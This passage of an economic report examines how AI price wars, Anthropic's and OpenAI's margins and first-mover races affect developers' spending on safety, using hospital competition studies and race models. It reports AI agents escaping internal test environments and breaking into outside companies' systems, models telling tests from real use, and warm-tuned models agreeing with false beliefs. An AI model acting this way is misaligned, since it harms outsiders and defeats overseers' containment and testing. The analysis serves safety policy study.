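| 30 July | GPT-5.6 Luna, after an 80% cut | 0.20 | 1.20 | 0.02 |
| 21 August | GPT-5.6 Sol, for three months | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 September | Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic's flagship) | 10.00 | 50.00 | 0.25 |
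| 22 September | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.20 |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Luna | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| 29 September | GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 | 0.10 |

The price of cached tokens strongly affects the cost of running a coding agent, which uses a model to write and test software over many steps and rereads the whole conversation at each step. Woolf puts cached tokens at 96 to 99 percent of the agent's token use. A session with 10 million cached tokens, 100,000 new input tokens and 50,000 output tokens costs $6.75 with Opus 5 and $3.40 with Opus 5.5. The customer's bill falls by about half, although Anthropic lowered the input and output prices by only a fifth.

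From April to October, the average price per token on Vercel's platform fell to 43 percent of its April level, while total spending rose. As with the July figures, part of the fall may be due to customers switching to cheaper models.

### Lower costs or thinner margins

Anthropic and OpenAI both said they were passing on savings. According to *What AI slowdown?* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic said Opus 5.5 needs less compute than Opus 5, and OpenAI credited better caching and more efficient running of its models. Outsiders can't check either explanation without knowing what a token costs to produce, but arithmetic rules out some possibilities.

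OpenAI almost certainly gave up some margin per token when it cut Luna's input price from $1.00 to $0.20 per million tokens. To earn as much per token as before, it would have had to lower its own cost by 80 cents per million. Unless it was selling Luna at a loss in June, that cost was at most $1.00, so the reduction would have been at least 80 percent in five weeks, on the same model.

The terms of other price cuts also suggest a response to rivals. OpenAI discounted GPT-5.6 Sol for only three months, whereas a cut based on lower computing costs wouldn't need to end. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5, a mid-range model, at a price it planned to raise later, then decided in August to keep the launch price. Woolf describes the sequence as tit for tat between the two companies.

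The price cut for Opus 5.5 is more likely to reflect lower costs, since Anthropic says the new model takes less compute. But even a cut that passes on a saving can reduce the price-cost margin in dollars. If a million tokens cost $2 to produce and sell for $4, and both figures halve, the developer earns $1 instead of $2.

The incentive effect depends on what a customer is worth, though, because developers compete for customers rather than for individual tokens. If the lower price leads a customer to use three times as many tokens, that customer brings in $3 instead of $2. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's net revenue retention was about 900 percent at the end of September, which means that its customers of a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. Even if its margin on each dollar of sales had halved,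 Anthropic would have earned more than four times as much from them. Cheaper tokens have therefore not weakened the incentive effect at Anthropic so far.

### The limit set by open-weight models

Any company with suitable chips can run an open-weight model and sell access to it. These sellers compete, which pushes the price towards the cost of compute. A developer that keeps its model private can then charge at most the open model's price plus whatever customers will pay for the difference in quality.

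DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released the open-weight V4 Flash in April at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.28 per million output tokens. Luna's output price was 21 times as high in June and about four times as high after the July cut. GPT-6 Luna launched at less than twice V4 Flash's April output price and below its April input price. A chart OpenAI published with the July cut compares models by quality and cost per task. In that comparison, Luna at its old price would have done worse than V4 Pro, another DeepSeek model.

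For a task like sorting customer emails, either company's small model may be good enough, so customers won't pay more for the private one. A bank rewriting its payment software has more to lose from errors and may pay far more for a slightly better model. The limit should therefore affect small models most, and the prices are consistent with this. Fable 5.1 kept its June predecessor's prices of $10 for input and $50 for output, although Anthropic cut the cached price by three quarters. OpenAI charged the same $10 and $50 for its own flagship, GPT-6 Astra.

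### Anthropic's margins

Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to add the third quarter. The table combines the filed figures reported by Rijo and in Tully's (2026) *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, Nolan's (2026) *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* and, in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai, 吕's (2026) *Anthropic更新招股书*. The first-quarter figures come from subtracting later quarters from totals for longer periods.

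| 2026 | Revenue | All compute and infrastructure | Operating margin | Adjusted operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | −35% | about −12% |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 8% | 19% |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | −3% | 15% |

The adjusted margin excludes share-based pay and a programme that matches employees' donations. The 15 percent in the filing replaces the 11 percent that Mowshowitz took from earlier press reports. Anthropic's net losses were far larger, at about $104 billion over the nine months, according to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies. About $94 billion of that came from non-cash accounting charges, mainly because notes that convert into Anthropic shares had become more valuable.

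A much higher figure, 85 percent, appears in the title of a newsletter by Palazzolo, in *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*. It is the gross margin for the first half of 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, gives revenue of $16.28 billion and a cost of serving customers of $2.4 billion, which leaves 85 percent. The figure excludes the compute that Anthropic used to research and train models. Its total compute bill was about $8.9 billion, so at least $6.5 billion of compute doesn't count against the 85 percent. (Kahn puts research compute at $9.7 billion, but this is more than the total, so it probably covers all research spending.)

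If all compute counted as a cost of sales, the gross margin would be about 45 percent. Before the filing, PitchBook (2026) used data on compute to estimate a second-quarter gross margin of about 44 percent. That estimate may be this low because it counted some research compute as a cost of sales.

Anthropic's gross margin rose from around 12 percent in the first half of 2025 to 85 percent a year later. The earlier figure is based on revenue of $1.16 billion and a cost of serving customers of about $1.0 billion, which is implied by Kahn's growth rate. The amount left after serving customers rose from roughly $140 million to $13.9 billion. Whatever effect competition had on prices, the cost of serving customers fell as a share of Anthropic's revenue.

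That comparison ends in June, before the largest price cuts. Nolan reports that between the second and third quarters, lower prices on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million. Adding this back, with costs unchanged, would raise the adjusted operating margin from 15 percent to about 18, so price cuts could explain most of the fall from 19 percent. This calculation assumes that customers would have used just as much at the old prices, and it ignores any savings from new models being cheaper to run.

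Anthropic attributes the decline in its margin mainly to $5.0 billion of compute that it bought under short-term commitments, at much higher prices than it pays under long contracts. If that compute cost even a fifth more than it would have under long contracts, the extra expense was over $800 million, which is more than the loss from the price cuts. The third quarter therefore offers some evidence that competition is reducing margins, but rising costs could explain the same decline. The fourth quarter will be a better test, because Opus 5.5 was on sale for only the last nine days of the third quarter.

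Expensive compute also means that Anthropic's average gross margin overstates what it gains from one more sale. In the first half of the year, it spent an average of 15 cents serving each dollar of sales. If serving an extra customer requires short-term compute at twice the usual price, the cost is 30 cents per dollar of sales and the margin on that sale is 70 percent.

### OpenAI and developers with less visible accounts

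The journalist Ed Zitron first reported OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, and the Financial Times verified his reporting. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion. OpenAI spent $2.60 for each dollar of revenue. Its net loss, which includes items outside ordinary operations, was $60.4 billion.

These accounts end before the price cuts, so they can't show their effect. A large operating loss also doesn't mean that each sale lost money. In the last quarter of 2025, Anthropic took in less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on compute, and two quarters later it took in $2.08. Evans (2026), a technology analyst, thinks running models for customers clearly earns a positive gross margin, though prices and margins across the industry are far from settled.

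It isn't known whether margins are rising or falling at Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers. Google and Meta can pay for models out of their advertising profits, and customers don't pay separately for the models built into their products. SpaceX, which owns xAI, also rents compute to Anthropic, so a profit on AI as a whole wouldn't show what xAI's models earn. DeepSeek's low prices could come from efficient models, thin margins or a willingness to lose money, and the prices alone don't show which.

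The main evidence therefore comes from Anthropic, which is unusually successful. A developer with weaker models may have had to match the price cuts without a comparable rise in use, so its margins could be much thinner.

### Whether models are becoming commodities

Woolf thinks AI models are becoming a commodity, meaning that buyers treat every seller's version as the same and choose the cheapest, as hospitals do with generic injectable drugs. Programmers can try another company's model by changing one setting, and they often struggle to tell the leading models apart. If Woolf is right, Anthropic's margins won't last. Ara Kharazian, lead economist at Ramp, which sees what businesses spend through its payment cards, told Fortune that OpenAI and Anthropic are in a price war that reduces their ability to profit from AI. He expects AI to get cheaper as it spreads, as other technologies have.

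Customers have reasons to look for savings. A consultant told Axios that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Matt Rogers, who runs the household-appliance company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating".

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues the opposite, as the economist Brad DeLong relays. It considers open-weight models noticeably worse for serious professional work and expects chips and electricity to stay scarce until at least 2027. It argues that as long as customers want more tokens than developers can supply, a developer with one of the best models can charge according to what the work is worth to the customer. SemiAnalysis therefore assumes gross margins above 70 percent.

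An 85 percent gross margin supports SemiAnalysis's view, because sellers of a commodity can't usually keep so much of their revenue. But scarcity also raises what developers pay for compute. Anthropic has bought expensive short-term compute, which suggests that the owners of chips and data centres are collecting part of the gain.

The best model seems to command a premium, but only briefly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September at $10 for input and $50 for output. Three weeks later it offered Opus 5.5, which it said performs as well, for $4 and $20. OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September at the same price as Fable 5.1. By the end of the month it was selling GPT-6.1 Sol, which Woolf found comparable in his own use, for a fifth of that price. Customers who waited a month could save 60 to 80 percent. Each developer undercut its own flagship, presumably because its rival would otherwise have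 done so.

Market shares also move quickly. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to Ramp data reported by Axios. By October, OpenAI was gaining ground, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Heating Up* (2026). Factors other than price also contributed. Mowshowitz attributes Anthropic's slower third quarter partly to users' dislike of several Opus models and to Astra's quality.

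If that is right, customers respond strongly to visible quality as well as to price, so price competition does less damage to investment in quality. This effect supports investment in safety only where customers notice how safe a product is.

### Why investors' money matters more than margins for now

The budget effect is weak at a firm that can easily raise money from investors. OpenAI spent almost $21 billion more than it earned from its business in 2025, so its margin did not limit its spending that year.

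Anthropic depends even less on its margin to fund its spending. Mowshowitz calculates that it had raised $141 billion by October and still had $131 billion. Its operations generated about $3.45 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after spending on equipment, according to Tully. At the end of September it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Its listing in November then raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). One percentage point of operating margin was worth $170 million in the third quarter, or about a thousandth of the September total. With these reserves, Anthropic can keep or expand almost any safety programme through several bad quarters if its leaders want to.

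Investors provide this money because they expect profits later, so a price war could reduce their funding long before developers ran out of cash. 吕 cites market reports that investors valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion in early November, down from an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, and that OpenAI had lowered a fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. She also mentions falling technology shares and the rising cost of financing data centres, so the reports don't isolate the effect of price competition.

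Compute commitments could tie developers' spending more closely to their margins. Anthropic has signed contracts and leases worth about $895.4 billion, with about half due by the end of 2030. About $213.8 billion of this depends on conditions or comes with a right to withdraw. About $69.8 billion is due in the twelve months from October 2026, slightly more than the $67.8 billion that Anthropic would earn in a year at its third-quarter pace.

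Anthropic's customers have promised much less. About 80 percent of its first-half revenue came from businesses that pay by use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. According to Kahn, as of June customers had committed to spend about $10.8 billion that Anthropic had not yet earned.

If demand keeps growing, the contracts should improve margins by replacing expensive short-term compute. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) notes that continued exponential growth would easily cover the commitments, but that Anthropic could struggle to pay if demand is close to its limit.

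A slowdown could also make the price war worse. If a developer must pay for its compute even when the chips are idle, using them to serve another customer costs very little extra. It therefore gains from a sale at almost any price, as an airline does from filling an empty seat. If several developers had idle chips at once, competition could push prices well below the level that covers their compute contracts. A developer short of cash would then have to cut spending that it can still cancel, such as hiring and research, because its compute bills are fixed. Some hospitals made similar cuts after the 2008 crash, when they dropped unprofitable services.

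A stock market listing adds another kind of pressure, because a listed company reports its margins every quarter to shareholders who can sell. At Anthropic, the founders control 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders, and a trust with no financial stake generally elects a majority of the directors, so outside shareholders can't force the company to cut its safety work. But by selling they can still drive down the share price, which makes pay in shares less attractive to staff and raises the cost of new capital.

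OpenAI filed confidentially for its own listing in June, according to PitchBook. Observers now expect the listing in 2027, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Unless OpenAI's finances have improved greatly since 2025, it will have to explain much larger operating losses to shareholders than Anthropic will.

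## Which kinds of AI safety buyers can see and pay for

In England's internal market for hospital care, waiting times fell where hospitals had more rivals, but heart-attack deaths rose. Buyers could see only the waiting times. Buyers can also see some aspects of AI safety but not others. How competition affects each aspect should depend on whether buyers can tell a careful developer from a careless one, and on whether carelessness harms them or somebody else.

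| Kind of safety | Example of a failure | Can the buyer see the risk beforehand? | Who suffers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | A coding assistant deletes files | Mostly, in a trial | The buyer |
| Data protection | A bank's client records leak | Partly, through contracts and audits | The buyer and its clients |
| Protection of vulnerable users | A chatbot encourages a delusion | Rarely | The user, who may not be the buyer |
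| Safeguards against misuse | A model helps someone make a weapon | Hardly ever | Mostly outsiders |
| Work against loss of control | An AI agent escapes its test environment and attacks another company | No, and the developer may not see it either | Mostly outsiders |

Even reliability is only partly visible to buyers. More than 60 percent of business buyers pay for some form of trial, according to Forrester's *The State Of Business Buying*. A trial of 10,000 requests will almost certainly reveal an error that occurs once in 1,000 requests. An error that occurs once in a million requests has only about a 1 percent chance of appearing in such a trial, although it could still ruin a customer who sends millions of requests a year.

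Vulnerable users are harder to protect through the market because they may like the safer model less. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The tuned models were 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or agreeing with false beliefs. They scored about as well as more reliable models on standard tests, so a buyer comparing scores would have missed the difference. A parent or school might pay for a model that contradicts a troubled teenager when it should, but a teenager choosing alone might prefer one that agrees.

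Some misuse harms the buyer, as when a thief steals a company's login and runs up its bill or reads its files. Companies will pay to prevent that, but they have much less reason to pay for a safeguard that stops a stranger from using the same model to attack someone else.

Loss of control can cause harm before there is a buyer. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of internal environments that were supposed to be secure and broke into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The developers were running these agents themselves, so no customer could have prevented the attacks by choosing a safer product.

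### A safeguard that no buyer can see

Suppose a bank that sends 10 million requests a year is choosing between two models that cost the same and do its work equally well. The first leaks confidential data once in every million requests and the second once in every five million. If each leak costs the bank $200,000, leaks will cost it $2 million a year with the first model and $400,000 with the second. The bank should be willing to pay up to $1.6 million a year extra for the second model, provided it can check the leak rates.

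Now suppose that the models leak at the same rate and differ only in that one has a safeguard against helping to make weapons. The safeguard costs its developer $5 million a year, never interrupts a legitimate request, and can't be detected by anyone outside the company. Neither the bank nor any other buyer has a reason to prefer either model.

If reducing leaks wins the developer 10 banks, the improvement is worth $20 million at a margin of $2 million per bank, and $10 million if competition halves the margin. The weapons safeguard wins no customers, so it earns the developer nothing at either margin. A developer that wanted only profit would leave the safeguard out no matter how much money the company made.

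Competition can affect such a safeguard only through the developer's budget, its owners' aims, liability or the law. Owners who care about the victims might pay the $5 million anyway, but a price war could leave them unable to. A rich developer that cared only about profit would still save the money. Liability would give that developer a reason to pay if a court could trace an attack to its model. Bengio and colleagues consider it unclear whether existing law can do this, because responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the companies that build products on it and their users. A price war could also weaken liability by leaving a developer with too little money to pay large damages. A law could require the safeguard whatever the developer earned, but competition might make developers more tempted to evade it.

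Even a safeguard that customers can't see may protect a developer's profit, because an attack might become public and customers might then leave the developer whose model had helped. Suppose a safeguard costs $5 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of such a scandal by one in 10,000. If a scandal would cost the developer $50 billion in future profit, the safeguard is worth $5 million a year, just enough to cover its cost. If competition halves the future profit, the safeguard is worth only $2.5 million a year, and a profit-seeking developer would drop it. Thin margins can therefore weaken the incentive to fund even a hidden safeguard, but only if customers would learn of the attack, blame the model and have a better alternative.

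Real safeguards also get in the way of legitimate work. If a filter refuses harmless questions from biologists and 1,000 customers leave, the developer loses $4,000 in profit at a margin of $4 per customer, but only $2,000 at a margin of $2. The developer with the higher margin therefore has the stronger incentive to loosen the filter, which is the opposite of the original worry about price competition.

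### When customers noticed a safeguard

In 2026, customers objected to a costly safeguard at Anthropic, whose gross margin was about 85 percent. On 9 June, the company began keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, starting with Claude Fable 5. An attacker can split a harmful task across many sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each exchange separately and then deletes it may not detect the pattern.

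Many businesses disliked the rule. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Plans to Tweak Data Retention Rules After Enterprise Concerns* cites a report that by the next day Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 while its lawyers studied the rule. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that most regulated buyers wanted zero data retention, under which the developer analyses each exchange and then discards it. Mowshowitz mentions the retention rule among the reasons Anthropic did relatively badly in the third quarter.

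Anthropic then redesigned the safeguard with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system (*Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, Anthropic, 2026). In the new system, a business can store the data in its own cloud account under its own encryption keys. Automated monitoring still looks for signs of serious misuse, but it alerts the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to read anything. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, though customers may have to pay their cloud provider for storage.

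Competition probably influenced the change. According to *Response to customer criticism*, Anthropic confirmed its plan a day after OpenAI presented a way to detect misuse without permanently storing customers' data. But Reuters reported that Anthropic had been working on the change for months, so OpenAI's presentation may have affected only the timing.

The outcome was mixed for safety. Buyers got better data protection, and the 30-day requirement stayed in place. But Anthropic promised eligible customers zero data retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until the new system was ready. It announced this on 1 September, and the system reached public beta only in late November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Anthropic says effective detection requires stored data, so for part of the autumn it accepted weaker monitoring of some customers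 to keep them.

The new arrangement also makes customers more responsible for protecting outsiders. A bank has a strong reason to act on an alert about a stolen password. It gains less from investigating whether an employee used the model to harm a stranger, although its legal duties and reputation may still lead it to do so.

Another safeguard drew a wave of criticism from AI researchers and others in the week Fable 5 launched (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page safety document, and the criticism began once they found it. They objected partly to the secrecy, so users might have accepted the same safeguard if Anthropic had announced it clearly. Still, in both cases customers reacted to a safeguard's drawbacks and had no comparable way to notice the attacks it prevented.

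### What business buyers reward

The best survey evidence that buyers value safety is from 2024. The investment firm Menlo Ventures asked businesses why they switched to a new language model, and 46 percent mentioned security and safety, 44 percent price, and 42 percent performance (quoted in Willison 2024). Menlo invests in Anthropic, and its question combined security, which protects the buyer, with every other kind of safety. Menlo also linked Anthropic's growing share of the business market to companies that switched when Claude 3.5 Sonnet became the best model available.

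Safety is less prominent in more recent surveys, though they ask different questions. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports on 820 AI decision-makers at organisations in the first half of 2026. Their leading measures of success were productivity (55 percent) and lower costs (51 percent). They may also have cared about safety, because a company can require a minimum level of security and still judge a project by the money it saves.

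Many buyers also can't investigate what they are buying. In a survey of business AI buyers that Fortune (2026) covered in March, a third said their main obstacle was that they lacked the capacity to research and test new tools. Larger companies may do better. Forrester found that a typical purchase that includes generative AI involves 14 people, twice as many as other purchases, and that buyers think larger groups lower their risk, though these groups are presumably looking for risks to their own company.

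None of these surveys measures how many customers a developer would gain by becoming safer, the number that determines the incentive effect. Buyers' behavior after the attack on Hugging Face in July is slightly more informative. By October, OpenAI was gaining on Anthropic in business customers, so the attack evidently didn't drive buyers away in large numbers. But OpenAI had cut its prices and released a much better model in the meantime, and Anthropic's agents had also broken into outside systems, so OpenAI might have gained more without the attack.

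Published ratings could make hidden safety visible. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), whose latest edition appeared in July. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, publishes it partly to put pressure on companies' reputations. Seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators:

| Developer | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
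|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | C− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D− | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

No developer scored higher on existential safety, which covers preparation for catastrophes such as loss of control, than on current harms. One would expect this if developers invested mainly where customers could see the results. But nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe, so the existential safety grades might be low even if buyers cared a great deal. The reviewers judged the companies' attempts against the size of the problem and found them "entirely inadequate".

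The AI Safety Index is of limited use to buyers. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely a particular model performs in use, because they also cover governance and transparency. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found that even the four highest-ranked developers had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

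Newer ratings test models directly. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found wide differences in how well leading models' safeguards resist misuse. Whitehead's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (2026) describes a tracker that found large differences in how models behave as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst.

However, better information can't do much when the harm falls on outsiders. If a rating showed the bank that one model was easier to misuse for weapons, the bank would still have no reason to avoid it unless it feared bad publicity or its managers cared about the victims. Matt Rogers of Mill told Axios that some open models "are as good without the price tag". That may well be true of everything his company would notice, but the company might not notice risks to outsiders.

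### Whether a reputation for safety wins customers

Buyers who can't test a model might still judge it by its developer's reputation. A bank might reason that a developer known to worry about biological weapons is probably also careful with client records. A safeguard that no customer needs could then earn the developer money, as long as people knew it took such risks seriously.

Anthropic is the obvious case. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* treats the company's concern with safety as a source of its strength, but acknowledges that cynics ask why it would release a model like Fable if such models are so dangerous. Some of Anthropic's behaviour is hard to explain as marketing. In 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down an offer to run OpenAI. Dubach (2026), in *Two Anthropics*, considers this the greatest sacrifice he could have made to signal his sincerity.

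Dubach nevertheless thinks safety is more of a constraint on Anthropic's business than a lasting advantage. He says the company won contracts in regulated industries because Claude did well when procurement teams compared models. Anthropic's limits on military use led to a court fight with the US Department of Defense, and he argues that safety commitments have slowed some products and reduced the number of customers the company can serve. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) attributes the company's lead largely to its early focus on business customers, an explanation that also doesn't require buyers to care about weapons or loss of control.

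The way Anthropic presents itself to investors fits both views. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to bear real costs for safety. If he's right, the company expected investors to see expensive safety work as a drawback, though customers may want something different.

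Present evidence seems to favor the objection that businesses buy reliability. Anthropic's growth tracked the quality of its models, and its customers pushed back when a safeguard inconvenienced them. Reputation could still decide a contract when two models perform about equally well, which is increasingly common. But reputation depends on what people believe about a developer's safety work, and a developer can neglect a hidden safeguard for years without changing those beliefs.

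### Where the hospital findings apply

| | Hospitals | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets prices | A regulator, or hospitals and insurers in negotiation | The developer, sometimes with negotiated discounts |
| Who sees quality | Patients see service and waiting times; buyers see death rates only if someone publishes them | Buyers see everyday reliability; outsiders see little of the work on misuse or loss of control |
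| Where harm falls | Mostly on patients | On buyers, users or outsiders, depending on the failure |
| Owners' aims | Often public or non-profit | Mostly profit, alongside a stated public purpose at Anthropic |
| Source of funds | Payments for care, savings and loans | Investors and customers, plus advertising profits at Google and Meta |
| Speed of entry | Slow, because a rival has to build a hospital | Slow for a new leading model, fast for a company that sells access to an open-weight one |

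The ease of entering the market matters because reputation gives a seller a reason to maintain quality only when it has future profit to lose. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies do it. A company that rents chips to run someone else's open-weight model has invested far less and can leave the market if something goes wrong. Competition from such companies could therefore harm safety more than the same price pressure from another large developer.

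The hospital evidence closest to everyday reliability and data protection is on quality that buyers could observe, such as English waiting times and American patients' ratings of their stays. It suggests that price competition need not harm reliability and may improve it. Rare failures that a trial wouldn't reveal are more like heart-attack deaths in the internal market, or contamination at a drug factory. Buyers suffer from these failures but can't compare sellers' risk of them beforehand, so price competition could make them more common.

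Vulnerable users are badly placed to judge what they're getting, as were the dementia patients who received worse care where American hospitals had more rivals. But the cause of any harm is likely different. Hospitals earned little or nothing from dementia patients and may have wanted fewer of them, whereas a chatbot company may profit from a lonely user who talks to its model all day. The hospital result is a reason for concern about vulnerable users, but it doesn't predict how thinner margins would affect them.

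Findings about hospitals competing for patients have little relevance to safeguards against misuse, because hospitals harmed mainly the people they treated, while misuse of AI can harm people who aren't customers. Competition for customers could protect those outsiders only if careful work on reliability spread to work on misuse, and even within hospitals the various measures of quality were weakly related. Studies of lost revenue are more useful here, because misuse testing resembles the unprofitable services that non-profit hospitals cut after the 2008 crash. The largest developers aren't yet under that kind of financial strain, because investors still supply far more money than safety work costs.

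None of the hospital results apply to loss of control. A hospital can count its deaths, even if it doesn't publish the figures, but a developer can't reliably measure how its model will behave, partly because, as Bengio and colleagues note, models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. The harm can also begin before a model is on sale. At that stage, price and margin don't directly affect how carefully the developer contains the model, and how soon a rival will have an equally capable one may matter much more.

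## Competition to be first: economic models of AI races

An AI developer that releases a model a month after a rival may find that customers have already built their products around the rival's model. Economists call the extra profit or power that goes to whoever arrives first a *first-mover advantage*. The hospital research covers nothing closely comparable, because a hospital that opens a heart unit a month after its rival loses little more than that month's patients. Most of what economists know about how first-mover advantage affects AI safety therefore comes from theory.

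Competition to be first can reduce safety even when margins are high, and high margins can strengthen this effect. Suppose a month's lead would bring a developer 100 million extra sales. At a margin of $5 per sale, a month of extra testing costs the developer $500 million in lost profit. If a price war cuts the margin to $1, the same month costs $100 million, so the developer has less to gain from skipping the tests.

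But a price war can also speed up the race when a leading model's premium lasts only a few weeks, as in September 2026. If the newest model earns $5 per sale and older ones earn $4, being first is worth an extra $1 per sale. If competition cuts those margins to $4 and $1, being first is worth an extra $3, even though both margins have fallen. The pressure to hurry depends on the gap between the leader's and followers' margins, which average margins don't show.

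### The first race model

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an early and influential model of an AI race in 2016. Each team has a capability x and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety work slows a team down, so its performance is x − s. The team with the highest performance builds the AI, and the chance of a disaster is 1 minus that team's level of safety.

Suppose, in a model without prices or margins, that the leading team's capability is 3.0 and its rival's is 2.6. A rival that considers losing as bad as a disaster will give up all its safety work if that lets it win, and its performance would then be 2.6. To be sure of winning, the leader must keep its own safety below 0.4, which makes the chance of disaster at least 60 percent. If the gap in capability were only 0.1, the chance would be at least 90 percent.

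In models of AI races, teams can create more danger when they know each other's capabilities, because teams that discover they are close competitors cut more corners. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, trace this result to the extreme assumption that the slightest lead guarantees victory. When their model lets luck affect who wins, teams generally sacrifice less safety, and knowing each other's capabilities often makes the race safer.

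Emery and his co-authors also question the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster, since a losing team's AI can do harm too. When they give the losers more influence over the total risk, the race becomes more dangerous. Losers tend to cut the most corners, and each team has less reason to be careful if the outcome depends partly on the others.

### More rivals, less safety?

Most of the worry about competition assumes that more rivals mean less safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach that conclusion with a model of firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides its resources between speed and safety:

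speed + safety = the firm's resources

Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, and spending on safety lowers the chance that its AGI causes a catastrophe. When more firms divide the same total resources, each has less to spend and devotes a larger share of it to speed. For example, two firms with 30 units each might spend half on safety, so the winner would have spent 15 units on it. Six firms with 10 units each might spend only a fifth on safety, so the winner would have spent 2. Total spending on speed would have risen from 30 units to 48.

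The number of firms also determines whether AGI is worth building for the firms themselves. Below a critical number, a firm expects to gain from building it first. Above that number, the catastrophe is so likely that building AGI first has a negative expected value, yet firms keep racing. In an account published by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work, Dziuda explains that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well try to win.

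Suppose the winner of an AI race gains $100 billion if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe would cost every firm $400 billion, and its probability is 25 percent whoever wins. The expected value of winning is 0.75 × 100 − 0.25 × 400, or −$25 billion, while the expected value of losing is −$100 billion. The expected loss from a catastrophe is $100 billion either way, so it cancels out, and winning is worth $75 billion more than losing. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) builds its whole model of the race on this cancellation, which is exact only if every firm is equally likely to cause a catastrophe. A firm that is much more careful than its rivals has a further reason to want to win, and one that knows it is careless has a reason to let another firm win.

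More money always brings AGI sooner. When the number of firms is below the critical number, more money also lowers the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe when it arrives, because firms spend some of it on safety, but above that number it raises the chance.

The model therefore supports the worry about thin margins only for an industry with few firms. If a price war leaves each of them with less to spend, AGI arrives later but is more dangerous. In an industry with many firms, the same loss of money would make AGI arrive later and be safer. A price war might also drive some firms out, and if the survivors took over the resources of those that left, the race would become safer. It could also reduce the value of AGI to the winner. If that value fell from $100 billion to $50 billion, the gain from beating a rival in the example would fall from $75 billion to $37.5 billion.

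Nobody knows whether today's industry is above or below the critical number. Investors' money still reduces the effect of thin profit margins on the largest developers' budgets.

The result about the number of firms assumes that new firms take resources from existing ones. In practice, a new developer may bring in investors who would never have funded its rivals, which increases the total resources available. Speed and safety also don't always compete for resources, since some work improves both.

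Polborn, one of the three economists, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025) assumes that safety costs no money but makes a technology less powerful. Each player decides how far to loosen the limits on its technology, and the risk of catastrophe depends only on the player with the loosest limits. A more cautious player gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its limits to match the loosest. A developer with a sincere mission would therefore end up as reckless as the rest, unless it placed no value on winning.

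Let N be the number of players, v the value of winning to the most reckless player (as a fraction of what it would lose in a catastrophe), and α a measure of how strongly a technological lead decides who wins. For the players to stop loosening their limits, they must have reached a point where

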